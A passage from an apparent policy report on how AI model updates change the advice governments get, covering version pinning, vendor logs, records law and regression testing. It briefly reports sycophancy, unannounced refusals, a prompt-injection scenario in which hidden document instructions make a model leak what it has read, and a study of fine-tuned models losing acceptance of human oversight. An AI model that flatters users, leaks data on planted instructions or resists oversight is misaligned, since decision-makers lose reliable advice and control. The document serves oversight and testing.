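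Google's names are no clearer. On its cloud service, the alias "gemini-2.0-flash" pointed to the version "gemini-2.0-flash-001", but in the next generation the alias and the version had the same name. A user's list of models in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes dated names for GPT-5.5 but not for GPT-5.6. A government that wants to rely on an undated name should get the vendor to confirm in writing that the model's weights will not change.

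Whoever deploys a model in a government cloud has to choose an update setting as well as a version. Microsoft has offered three settings on Azure: a tool can move to each new default version, move only when its current version retires, or never move automatically, in which case it stops working on the retirement date. The last setting is the safest for high-stakes advice, provided a replacement is ready, because staff will notice that a tool has stopped working but may not notice that its advice now comes from a different model.

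That can happen with the other settings. When the May 2024 version of GPT-4o retired from Azure Government on 31 March 2026, Microsoft automatically moved standard deployments to GPT-4.1 where a matching deployment was available. Customers who had reserved their own computing capacity had to switch manually. Microsoft does not upgrade a tool automatically if the new version isn't available for the customer's region and deployment type.

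A government that runs a model on its own machines can pin it by keeping a copy of the weights and recording the copy's *hash*, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anything in the file does. Staff should do the same for the serving software, the filters, the system prompt and the settings. They can then confirm that the system they are using this month is the one they tested last month. Only this form of access lets a government fix the whole serving layer, and no vendor can retire the model. The answers can still change if the system reads web pages or ministry files that change.

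### What vendors promise, and how long a pin lasts

A pin lasts only until the vendor retires the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and OpenAI normally promises six months. Google makes the weakest promise about stability, saying that its stable models "usually don't change". The table gives the main terms as of early December 2026.

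| Service | Fixed version | Version that moves | Notice of retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dated snapshot, such as "gpt-5.1-2025-11-13" | Alias, such as "gpt-5.1-chat-latest" | Six months; three for specialised and image models; as little as two weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | Full model name, such as "claude-opus-5-5" | Short names of models older than the 4.6 generation | 60 days |
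| Google | Stable model, such as "gemini-3.5-flash" | "Latest" alias, with two weeks' notice of each change | At least two weeks for previews; on Google Cloud, a date announced once the next stable version is out |
| Microsoft, Azure Government | Chosen version with automatic upgrades off | Deployment that follows the default version | 60 days, with the date set 18 months after launch |

OpenAI reserves the right to shut models down sooner for safety or compliance reasons, and it does not always give the full six months' notice. Developers using GPT-5 got six months, from 11 June to 11 December 2026. But on 14 October OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, giving three months' notice for two models that many organisations had built on.

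Sixty days' notice is short for a government. Anthropic announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and shut it down on 30 November. In that time a ministry would have had to choose a successor, test it, get security approval and retrain staff, perhaps during an election or a budget. Anthropic does give the earliest possible retirement date for newer models well in advance. For example, it won't retire Claude Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, so a careful ministry can start preparing long before the formal notice.

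A vendor's plans can change quickly. On 18 September 2026, Google limited access to its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had used them before, but told those customers that the models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. On 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, it announced upcoming deprecations and automatic routing for Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Automatic routing presumably means that a newer model will answer requests sent to the old one. For an adviser, that is worse than a shutdown, because the change may go unnoticed. When a request to a retired Claude model fails, somebody has to find out why.

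The company that runs the servers may also retire a model on a different date from the company that made it. Microsoft scheduled the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to leave Azure Government on 1 October 2026, 15 weeks before OpenAI's own shutdown date. It will keep GPT-4.1 there until October 2027, nine months longer than OpenAI. Anthropic warns that Amazon's Bedrock and the Google-run version of its service follow their own retirement schedules. Two allied ministries that pin the same model on the same day could therefore lose access to it nine months apart.

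### What can change under a pin

Anthropic says that the weights behind a model name are fixed, but that the router, the safety classifiers and the software that selects words can change, which occasionally produces "minor differences" in behaviour. Some differences have been larger, as when faults in the software around the weights degraded Claude in August and September 2025.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) reports an unannounced change in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Huang gave the model the same moral dilemmas in June and August 2026, using the same model name and software. At the low reasoning setting, the model reasoned before 59% of its answers in June and none in August. It also began refusing two dilemmas about veterinary medicine that it had answered before.

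The loss of reasoning doesn't explain everything. When Huang tested the model with reasoning switched off, the effect of the order in which the options appeared still fell by about half between June and August. That estimate rests on only 11 matched groups of questions, though two larger comparisons gave similar results. Huang also measured how far the answers shifted when the question was whether the model opposed an action rather than whether it approved. That shift was identical to three decimal places in both months, so a ministry that tracked only this measure would have concluded that nothing had changed.

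Huang could not identify the cause. A changed safety filter could explain the new refusals, and a new rule about when the model should reason could explain the missing reasoning, but neither would obviously change the effect of option order. The six days when Claude Sonnet 5 behaved oddly are a similar case.

Most pinned versions are probably more stable than that. When Huang repeated identical questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same answer 97.5% of the time after four weeks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 98.8% of the time after two weeks. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same answer only 86% of the time, but its average position on the dilemmas hardly changed, so the changed answers were probably ordinary variation between runs.

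The software between the official and the model can change too. Huang intercepted what some popular developer tools send to the vendor along with a user's question. By default, Anthropic's tool added a 17,766-character system prompt about software engineering and descriptions of 30 tools. A ministry that reaches a pinned model through such a program has fixed the weights, but the vendor can still change much of the text the model receives before each question.

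The interface also has versions. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version dated 21 October 2026, and its newest models already did not support the setting. A ministry might keep the temperature low to make an older Claude model less escalatory, as Elbaum and Panter did with a Mistral model. It would lose that control by upgrading the interface, even though the model's weights had not changed.

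### A weaker claim about GPT-4o

In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) claims that OpenAI silently changed a dated snapshot of GPT-4o between May and June 2026. If this were true, pinning a version might not keep even the model's weights fixed.

In the experiment, a DeepSeek model answered tasks using one of 11 prompting strategies, and GPT-4o judged each answer against one produced by a standard strategy. A program then used the winning strategies more often. Liu measured *coupling*, which is how much the preferences learned on one kind of task affected the results on another. Zero means no effect, and Liu counts anything above about 0.5 as substantial. In May, coupling averaged 1.18 over eight runs. In June, with the same protocol and the same snapshot name, it was exactly zero in all eight runs. Liu concluded that the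 only plausible explanation was a silent update.

A technical fault is more likely. The program picks strategies at random and adjusts its preferences after each comparison, so even choosing winners at random would make the preferences uneven, as Liu's random baseline shows. Exactly zero coupling in every run suggests that the preferences never changed, which could happen if GPT-4o's replies failed to arrive or if the program couldn't read them.

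Liu also reached GPT-4o through a reseller, which could have passed the requests to a different model. When Liu repeated the experiment on 27 June through another service, the strong effect came back in all ten runs. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot, it would have had to change it back within weeks. The statistical test shows that the difference between the May results and the eight earlier June runs is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't distinguish an update from a fault, and one fault in a shared connection could have spoiled all eight runs.

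The study is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI changes its snapshots. It is more useful as a warning about resellers, because a ministry that buys access through one pins only a model's name and relies on the reseller to send its questions to that model.

### The CrowdStrike comparison

Ordinary software has the same weakness. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sells a program that watches computers for attacks. Customers could stay one or two releases behind the newest version so that others would find any faults first, but this did not delay content files, the small sets of data that tell the program what to look for. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty content file. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, and the failure grounded flights and disrupted hospitals.

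Customers who had kept an older version of the program also received the faulty file. CrowdStrike explained in its review that the version setting applied only to the program, not to these files. Staying one or two releases behind did not help, because the fault affected every release since February. Computers that were offline for the 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew the file were unaffected. The company then promised to release such files in stages and let customers control when they arrived.

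A model's weights are like CrowdStrike's program, and its safety filters are like the content files. Vendors have a good reason to keep the filters and content files outside customers' control, since a new attack may need a response within hours. But a filter change is harder to notice than a crashed computer, because an AI adviser that has begun to block some questions about blockades may seem to be working normally. CrowdStrike's customers eventually got some say over when content updates reach them, and governments could ask AI vendors for the same say over filter changes.

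### The case against pinning

Pinning a model version also keeps its faults. A government that had managed to freeze the August 2025 version of OpenAI's "gpt-5-chat-latest" would have missed the large drop in sycophancy by October. A customer who had pinned the faulty April 2025 weights of GPT-4o would not have benefited from the rollback and would have had to notice the flattery themselves.

Pinning can also leave a government without security fixes. Suppose attackers learn to hide instructions in a document that make a model reveal what else it has read. If the vendor fixes this with a new filter, pinned customers get the fix too, because the pin doesn't cover the filter, but they don't get a fix that requires new weights. A government running its own copy gets neither unless its staff install them. So the vendor changes that still reach pinned customers have some value for security, though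 they are a nuisance to anyone who wants stable advice.

The Pentagon has made the strongest official case against old models. In a memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026) ordered its digital and AI office to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying models. Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the department could not work with models that were months or years old. He argued that military AI was a race, and that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment".

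For many uses this is a reasonable position. If a rival's newest model can find weaknesses in a navy's software, the navy wants to use the newest model to find them first. Most staff on GenAI.mil do paperwork, and a better model helps them with it. An old model is not necessarily safe either, because its faults may be well known only to the people who want to exploit them.

The argument is weaker for advice on whether to use force. A cabinet deciding about a blockade gains little from a model three months newer, unless its judgment is clearly better, and loses what its staff have learned about the old model's mistakes. The race also doesn't determine how much testing the 30 days should include. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where he wanted officials to remove obstacles, and he set up a monthly board with the power to waive requirements that are not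 in statute. A department that follows those instructions may have far less than a month to test.

Still, the order requires making the newest model available but does not expressly forbid keeping the previous one. A command could meet the deadline for general use and keep a pinned version for crisis advice, although that would go somewhat against Hegseth's remark about old models. The 30 days are a target, and the actual delay on GenAI.mil may be shorter or longer.

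In the same memorandum, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days. The following month, Anthropic's dispute with the government over permitted uses led to Trump's order against the company. The terms of use mattered more to the affected officials than any policy on versions.

The last objection to pinning, and perhaps the most serious for an alliance, is that vendors retire old versions. Pinning delays changes, which then arrive together when the user has to move to a newer model. A ministry that pinned GPT-4.1 and then moved straight to GPT-5.6 would get in one day the whole increase in risk appetite that the Rethink Priorities tests found over several releases. OpenAI now recommends that GPT-4.1's users move to GPT-6 Luna, an even newer model that those tests did not include.

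Every customer who has pinned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI faces the same deadline of 14 January 2027. If ten governments all wait until the final week, the advice they get will shift at the same time, just as if OpenAI had updated them automatically. Allies can avoid this by agreeing to switch on different dates during the notice period and telling one another when they do. The advisers will then disagree more for a few weeks, but everyone will know that the staggered switch is the reason.

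OpenAI sometimes lets developers keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, and hopes to make past models available again one day. This commitment is useful for a later inquiry into what a model would have advised, but it gives a ministry no right to use a retired model now.

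### Which uses need which terms

Vendors' standard promises mostly cover the model's weights and retirement date, so a government that needs more must put it in a contract. The most useful term is a ban on silent substitution. If the named model is unavailable, the service must return an error or clearly label the answer as another model's. Anthropic already tells users when Fable 5's filter passes a request to Opus 4.8, so the demand has precedent.

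A second term should require the vendor to give notice before it changes routing, filters or the amount of reasoning. The contract can allow urgent security fixes at once if the vendor reports them within a day, since no vendor will agree to delay them and no government should want a delay. The government should also ask for the old and new versions to both be available long enough to run acceptance tests on the new one. OpenAI's normal six months is a good example.

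No contract can protect a customer from an order like the one that withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. A government that wants advice in a crisis therefore needs a second model that it runs itself, even if that model is weaker.

These precautions cost money and staff time, and it would be wasteful to apply them all to a speech or a translation.

| Use | Version to run | Terms to put in the contract |
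|---|---|---|
| Drafting, translation and summaries | The newest version, through an alias | Notice when the alias moves to a new version |
| Research and routine briefings | A snapshot, which staff replace at a time they choose within the notice period | At least 60 days' notice of retirement; no silent substitution; the model's exact name with every answer |
| Recommendations to ministers | A snapshot with a fixed reasoning setting and the government's own system prompt | Six months with both versions available; no silent substitution; notice of changes to routing, filters and reasoning |
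| Crisis advice, including on the use of force | A snapshot on reserved capacity, with a second model on the government's own machines | Direct access with no reseller; continued access after the retirement date; no silent substitution; the right to freeze all avoidable changes; a report within a day of any urgent fix |

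## Keeping a log of changes and of answers

A *change log* is a dated record of changes to a model or its settings, and of which version gave which answer. No single organisation can write all of it. In the tanker case, only the vendor knows that it updated the model on Tuesday, and only the first cabinet knows that it acted on Monday's advice. So the vendor and the government must each keep a log, with enough detail for somebody to match the two later.

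### The vendor's log

An entry in the vendor's log should let customers decide whether their own advice might have changed. Here is an invented entry for Tuesday's update:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| What changed | Weights, through new post-training; filters and vendor's system prompt unchanged |
| Old and new version | adviser-0302 replaced by adviser-0414 under the alias "adviser-latest" |
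| When | Tuesday, between 09:00 and 15:00 |
| For whom | Consumer app and programming interface, all countries; government cloud not affected |
| Why | Users complained that the model was hesitant |
| Known effects | Picks the riskier of two equal options in 71% of test questions, up from 38%; sycophancy unchanged; advice on the use of force not tested |
| Way back | adviser-0302 remains available by name for six months |

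The "known effects" are the most useful part of an entry and the hardest to get. OpenAI couldn't have warned customers about GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, because it hadn't tested for it. An entry should therefore also list what the vendor did not test, such as advice on the use of force, so that a ministry knows what to test itself.

Many entries are too vague to use. For example, "Improved helpfulness and tone" could describe any or none of the changes in advice from the tanker example. An entry should be specific enough that a customer who reads it could write down a question the model might now answer differently.

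Vendors will object that a detailed log gives away trade secrets. TAIRC argues in *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* that a proportionate record can leave out weights, private training data and exploitable technical details. It has to identify what changed and what the change was meant to do, and help users judge which of their earlier tests it affects. The example entry does this without helping a rival copy the model. Changes to filters are harder to log, since a precise description could help attackers get around them. The vendor can still report that it changed a filter on questions about weapons, and give the details only to customers who have agreed to keep them secret.

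### What vendors publish now

Vendors' public release notes are the closest thing to such a log. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* presents research by The Future Society, a policy organisation, on 143 changelogs from five AI developers between October 2023 and January 2025. The research found that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, for example by adding features or reaching more users, and that only 4.8% focused on safety and security.

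Those figures don't measure how often advice changed. The updates include events such as the launch of the Gemini app on iPhones, which gave more people access to the model without necessarily altering its answers. The analysis also couldn't count changes that vendors never announced. A ministry that relies on release notes has to pick the few relevant entries out of a lot of product news, and vendors disclose some changes late. OpenAI took 25 days to mention that it had cut GPT-5.2's reasoning time.

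Some vendors also publish their system prompts, as xAI does for Grok and Anthropic has done for its Claude apps. The prompts help people who use those apps, although outsiders can't confirm that the published text is the one in use. They are less useful to a ministry that has built its own tool, because that tool runs on a different prompt.

A *system card* is a vendor's description of a model's training, risks and test results. Vendors usually publish one when they launch a model, so a card can be out of date after the first update under the same name. TAIRC also cites Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which the average company's score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index covers much more than updates, but its results give no reason to expect competition to make vendors more open about updates.

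### The government's log

Suppose that the first cabinet had not yet paid by Wednesday. Overnight, its navy reported that the coastguard had called some patrol boats back to port. The staff add this report to the file and ask the model again, and the advice changes from "pay" to "refuse". Their log would contain these two entries:

| Field | Monday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 18:40 | 10:15 |
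| Official and purpose | Duty officer, for the evening cabinet meeting | Same officer, for the noon cabinet meeting |
| Question | "Should we pay the $40 million, or refuse and send an escort?" | Same wording |
| Earlier conversation and stored memory | None | None |
| Documents and web pages supplied | Seizure report, escort plan | Seizure report, escort plan, navy report on patrol boats |
| Model called | "adviser-latest" | "adviser-latest" |
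| Version that answered | adviser-0302 | adviser-0414 |
| System prompt | Prompt 12 | Prompt 12 |
| Settings | High reasoning, web search off | High reasoning, web search off |
| Answer (full text attached) | Pay | Refuse |
| Daily check question: when does your training data end? | March | July |
| What the official did | Put the recommendation in the briefing note | Reported the change to the cabinet secretary |

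If the government has built its own tool, the software can record most of this automatically. Programming interfaces usually return the name of the model that answered, which the tool should save along with the name it requested. The tool should also keep copies of any web pages the model used. The daily check question takes little effort and can reveal a change that leaves the version name the same, as it seems to have done with Claude Sonnet 5.

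A leader who uses a consumer app on a phone gets none of this. An aide can save the conversation, note the time, and look it up in the vendor's log. But if the leader asked the question at noon on Tuesday, while the vendor was still switching customers to the new version, the aide could not tell from the time which version had answered.

Spies would also want the log. Trump reportedly asked Grok a question about Maduro's capture that came close to revealing the operation. Even a list of times without the questions could show that a cabinet office had started asking for advice at three in the morning. A government should therefore encrypt the full entries, let very few people read them and record who does. It also has to ask what the vendor keeps, since the vendor's servers received the same questions.

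Secrecy makes it harder for a government to compare records with an ally. To make this easier, it can keep a separate index of only the time, version and settings of each answer. If the two cabinets in the original example exchanged these details, they would discover that they had consulted different versions without revealing what they had asked. They should still keep the index secret, because the times could reveal sensitive information.

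### Finding out why the advice changed

An official who sees "pay" on Monday and "refuse" on Wednesday will suspect an update or assume that the navy's report changed the model's assessment. TAIRC discusses a similar case, in which an agency's tests give different answers on Friday and Monday, and recommends establishing what is known before trying to explain the difference. The agency should keep the earlier result and check whether the model's name was an alias.

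The wording, system prompt and settings are the same in both log entries, so they can't have caused the change in the answer. The version and the documents both changed, so either or both could have. According to the vendor's log, the new version has new weights and recommends gambles more readily, but that doesn't prove that the update changed this answer.

To find out, the investigator runs the question again with every combination of version and documents, 50 times each, and counts how often the model recommends refusing. With invented results:

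| | Monday's documents | Wednesday's documents |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's version | 6 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Wednesday's version | 38 of 50 | 41 of 50 |

Changing the version raises the share of refusals by 64 percentage points, whichever documents the model is given. Adding the navy's report raises it by only 6 points. With 50 runs in each group, chance typically produces a difference of about 7 points, so the report may have had no effect. The update is a much more likely explanation than the report.

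Other patterns would point elsewhere:

- If both versions recommended refusing about 10% of the time with Monday's documents and 80% with Wednesday's, the new intelligence changed the advice, as it should.
- If all four shares were close to half, the two answers probably differed by chance.
- If only the new version with the new report usually recommended refusing, the update changed how the model weighs that kind of evidence.

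A changed system prompt would be a third difference to test. There would then be eight combinations and 400 runs, which a program can still finish quickly.

The experiment requires access to the old version. If the vendor has withdrawn it, the investigator can only compare Monday's logged answer with the new version's answers. In this example, the new version recommends paying in 12 of 50 runs (24%) with Monday's documents, so a single "pay" in Monday's log is weak evidence that the old version was different. If the staff had asked ten times on Monday and logged ten answers of "pay", the new version would produce the same result less than once in a million attempts. Staff can make the log far more useful by asking important questions several times and keeping every answer.

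Sometimes neither log contains an explanation, as with the change that Huang found in Claude Sonnet 4.6. The investigator should then report that the advice changed for an unknown reason. Blaming an update without evidence could start a needless quarrel with the vendor, or give a minister an excuse for a decision that turned out badly.

### What procurement rules require

American purchasing rules encourage agencies to ask about changes but do not guarantee that they will be told. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the director of the White House budget office, encouraged agencies to get documentation that lets them track an AI product's performance. It also directed them to ban vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on an agency's non-public questions and answers without the agency's consent.

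A second memo followed in December 2025, to carry out Trump's executive order against "woke AI". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to ask anyone selling them a language model for an acceptable use policy, a model or system card, user guidance, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask about system prompts, filters and any changes a reseller has made. The memo advises them to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights.

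Notice of updates appears only in a footnote, which says agencies should "consider" requiring new disclosures when a vendor adds AI "enhancements, features, or components" to a model under contract. A vendor could reasonably argue that a bolder or more flattering version of the same model is none of these. Both memos also exempt national security systems, although the December memo encourages agencies to apply its rules to those systems where practicable. The exemption probably covers tools that give some of the most important advice, such as advice on naval escorts.

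The General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for much of the US government, has considered stricter terms. Its March 2026 draft of a standard AI clause would have imposed new change-management requirements, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026). Contractors objected strongly. The same firm's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported that the agency substantially revised the draft in June, and mentions a trade-secret exemption from documentation duties. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, when a contractors' association submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

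According to another law firm, Alston & Bird, the revised clause would count both what the government submits and what the model generates as government data. That would strengthen an agency's claim to its questions and the model's answers. The name of the model version that answered is arguably neither submitted by the government nor generated by the model, so an agency that wants it should ask for it explicitly.

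In the European Union, the AI Act requires vendors of general-purpose models to keep their technical documentation up to date and to inform organisations that build the models into their own systems. The Act does not cover AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. *Proportional oversight* suggests treating updates in the spirit of the EU's code of practice for such models, so an update wouldn't need a full new risk assessment if it neither increased a model's capabilities nor weakened its safety features. That is sensible for most purposes, but a small change in the model's risk appetite might well pass as minor. Standard public documentation of every model change, which the same authors call for, would be more useful to a government that relies on the advice.

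### The Raskin and Garcia letter

*Records law*, which governs what officials must keep, can apply to a leader who uses a chatbot that no agency bought and that procurement rules therefore don't cover. Two members of Congress tested this after TIME reported that Trump had consulted Grok about Venezuela. In a letter dated 28 October 2026, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, asked Trump whether he had been seeking Grok's advice on his official duties.

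They told him that any prompts he, his staff or his advisers had submitted to chatbots for official purposes, and the answers they received, belonged to the United States. They named Grok, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. They base their argument on the Presidential Records Act, which covers documentary material that the president and his staff create or receive as part of their official duties.

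House Judiciary Democrats gave three reasons for concern. The first was that Trump had consulted an error-prone technology, but not Congress, about a military operation. Besides the misidentified Chinese cargo, they cited reports that overreliance on AI had contributed to a US strike on an Iranian school that killed at least 123 children. The Korea Times pointed out that neither case shows that Grok played a role. The second reason was security. The Democrats noted that a US soldier had used classified information to bet on Maduro's removal, and argued that unsecured chatbots created more openings for leaks.

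The third reason concerns updates. Raskin and Garcia argued that a chatbot's owner can alter it to suit his agenda. They gave the example of Musk, who had Grok changed to avoid "politically correct" answers. The altered chatbot praised Hitler in July 2025.

They requested a closed-door briefing by 11 November. According to Tech Times UK's *Did Trump Ask AI for Advice on Maduro?* (2026), they wanted to know how the White House retains AI conversations, what agreements it has with chatbot companies, and whether those companies can train their models on what officials type. They also asked about classified information and access by outsiders.

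A White House official replied through Politico that the White House "preserves all required records in accordance with the law" (Kimmins, 2026, *Trump Hit With Demand Over His Secret Chatbot Sessions*). The official did not say whether those records included any Grok conversations.

The administration disputes what the law requires, which makes the reply less reassuring. On 1 April 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional. The White House then told staff that they had to keep work-related texts on personal devices only if the texts were the only record of an official action or were otherwise unique, according to CREW's *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026). CREW, a watchdog group, was among those who sued.

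On 20 May they won a preliminary order in *Freedom of the Press Foundation v. Trump* (Bates, 2026), which requires White House offices to comply with the Act and preserve their records. Staff who use unofficial messaging accounts for official business must copy the messages to an official account within 20 days. The order names Signal and WhatsApp but not chatbots, and it's unclear whether a chatbot counts as a messaging account. It also doesn't bind Trump, although The Daily Record (2026) reported that his staff must keep any records he passes to them. If he never passed on his conversation with Grok, the order may not protect it.

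The administration appealed. American Oversight's *Lawmakers, National Security Veterans, and Former U.S. Archivists Urge Appeals Court* (2026) reports that former security officials who had served presidents of both parties told the appeals court that the Act does not discourage candid advice. American Oversight is a party to the case. The officials' experience was with human advisers, but it partly answers the worry that a log would stop leaders from asking honest questions. The officials also argued that a new president needs the previous president's records, including notes of conversations with foreign leaders that may exist nowhere else. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* reports that the appeals judges pressed the administration's lawyer to say where the president's authority over his documents ends. The case appears to be undecided.

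Raskin and Garcia could not compel an answer while their party was in the minority. Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, noted that they would be in line to chair their committees if Democrats won the House. Democrats won it the following week, so the two could have subpoena power from January 2027.

Even a complete transcript might not identify the version of Grok that answered. House Oversight Democrats' *Ranking Members Robert Garcia and Jamie Raskin Demand White House Preserve Trump’s* (2026), the committee members' own summary, mentions prompts and responses but not versions or settings. The Act covers what the White House created or received, so it would not cover a version name that stayed on xAI's servers. If the session ran on Musk's account, the White House may never have had a transcript either.

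xAI may still be able to identify the version if it knows the time of the conversation and has kept a record of its changes. The system prompts it has published since May 2025 might supply part of the answer. Investigators who want to know whether an earlier or later Grok would have given Trump the same forecast should therefore ask xAI to preserve its own log for December 2025, as well as asking the White House for the conversation.

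## Testing an update before officials rely on it

A log helps to explain a change in advice after it has happened. A government that still has the old version can also look for the change beforehand, by putting the same questions to both versions and comparing the answers. The steps, in order, are:

1. Write a private *regression battery*, a fixed set of test questions about decisions the government may face.
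2. Put the battery to the old version twice. This is a *null test*, and it shows how much the answers differ when nothing has changed.
3. Put the battery to the old and new versions side by side, with the same system prompt, documents and settings.
4. Score each trait separately.
5. Have experts read a sample of the answers without knowing which version wrote them.
6. Accept the new version, restrict it to some uses or refuse it, following rules written before the test.

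A ministry that has pinned a snapshot can test an update during the notice period. Users of a consumer app usually can't, because the old version disappears when the new one arrives. A few governments could start earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading AI systems before and after deployment, although it looks for security risks and weak safeguards rather than changes in policy advice. In June 2026 the institute said it was open-sourcing parts of its evaluation software, which could save a ministry some programming.

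### Writing the battery

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends a separate test objective for each category of risk. For a cabinet's adviser, the categories might be these:

| Trait | Test question | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on force | The tanker case without stated odds, so that the model has to judge the danger itself | Answers that recommend the escort |
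| Risk appetite | The tanker case with stated odds and a release fee that varies from $20 million to $60 million | The fee at which the advice switches from paying to refusing |
| Sycophancy | The tanker case twice, with the minister leaning towards paying in one copy and refusing in the other | The difference between the two copies |
| Tone | The tanker case, with a request for a short recommendation | Answers that press for haste when nothing in the file calls for it |
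| Accuracy | Questions about treaties, distances and fleets | Wrong answers |
| Refusals | Questions about blockades, weapons and casualties | Blocked or refused answers |

The ministry should keep its questions private, because a vendor could train a model on published ones, deliberately or by accident. Published crisis benchmarks are useful as templates for its own questions, but a good result on them may only show that the model has seen them before. Even private questions can't stay completely secret, because each test sends them to the vendor's servers. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend testing every update on both a fixed set of questions and a new one. The fixed set lets a ministry compare updates, and the new set shows whether the results hold for questions the vendor has never received.

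### Questions that reveal sycophancy

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a template for the sycophancy questions in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*. They asked 17 models whether various everyday choices were good or bad, 30 times each, without giving the user's opinion. They kept the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time, then asked again in a new conversation in which the user preferred the opposite. Depending on the model, the verdict reversed in 5% to 56% of answers. Across all the models, the rate was 39% for questions about education and 7% for the environment, so a ministry should write its question pairs about its own subjects.

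The test should also state the user's preference both ways. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) found that a small Llama model agreed 90% of the time with a user who thought books were better than movies, and disagreed about as often with a user who preferred movies. The model had a steady preference for books, which would have looked like flattery if the test had included only the first user.

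Suppose the old version recommends refusing the coastguard's fee in 45% of answers when the minister leans towards refusing and in 35% when she leans towards paying. With the new version, the figures are 75% and 15%. The average has risen only from 40% to 45%, but the gap has grown from 10 points to 60. A ministry that looked only at the average would miss a large rise in sycophancy.

The two copies should differ only in the preference. If one comes from a defence minister and the other from a finance minister, the model may have good reason to answer them differently. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) warns that tests using invented user profiles can misclassify this kind of personalisation as sycophancy. A minister may also give a reason that deserves agreement. The graders in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) allow for this by rating how valid each user's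 claim is, how much is at stake and how open the question is.

Asking another AI model to spot flattery in a single answer works poorly. Jiang and colleagues tested two small models as judges, which on average did little better than guessing. Larger judges may do better, but a ministry that has both the old and updated versions can compare their answers instead.

### Comparing the versions

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, by Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University, gives the most careful account of how to make the comparison. Kaplan trained copies of two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. He then tested whether the copies had become more self-interested, less willing to accept human oversight or more willing to help with harmful requests. Because he knew how much harmful advice each copy was trained on, he could check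 whether his test detected the change. He did not test any vendor's update, so his results are better evidence about how to test than about how much commercial models change.

In Kaplan's null test, which put the self-interest questions to the same model twice, the two scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. A ministry that skipped this test could easily blame an update for a difference of that size. The test also checks the pin. If the old version differs from itself by much more than chance would explain, something in the serving layer has probably changed, and the ministry should find out what before continuing.

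Kaplan also found that the same model's scores varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Customers can't choose the server, but they can alternate requests between the two versions over a few days, so that a temporary fault is likely to affect both.

An AI judge can do most of the scoring, and it doesn't have to be more capable than the model it scores. If it makes the same mistakes about both versions, the mistakes largely cancel out, unless the update changes something the judge can't detect. In Kaplan's comparisons, the judge caused only 2% to 16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from the models' randomness. Adding questions would therefore improve the test more than using a better judge.

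The questions also need to leave room for the answers to change. In one of Kaplan's tests, 97% of a model's replies had the top mark, so the scale could not show an improvement and could barely show a small decline. A ministry should mostly choose questions on which the old version gives mixed advice. It should also include a few on which any change would be alarming, such as whether to use nuclear weapons first.

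### Why an overall score can hide a change

Before his main experiments, Kaplan tested seven traits at once. The overall score of the model trained on harmful advice fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but its score for self-interest fell by about 18 points. Averaging hid this change, because if one of seven equally weighted traits falls by 14 points and the others stay the same, the overall score falls by only 2.

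The same thing happens with individual questions, as tests of real vendor updates show. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 public test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each. They compared each pair of models on knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. In six of the nine comparisons, the newer model had the higher average but did reliably worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions. On each of those questions, its rate of correct answers fell by at least 20 percentage points, too large a drop to be chance.

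Xu and Wu chose test sets on which the models' results were mixed, so the share would probably be lower among ordinary questions. None of their questions asked for policy advice. Even so, a ministry can't infer from a vendor's higher benchmark score that the new version is at least as good on the questions its officials ask.

Finding the questions that an updated model handles worse requires asking each one more than once. Xu and Wu counted 457 reliable changes in either direction, and a single run of each version could not have established any of them. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) found that testing smaller open models once missed 42% of the questions where performance had really changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those where it had not.

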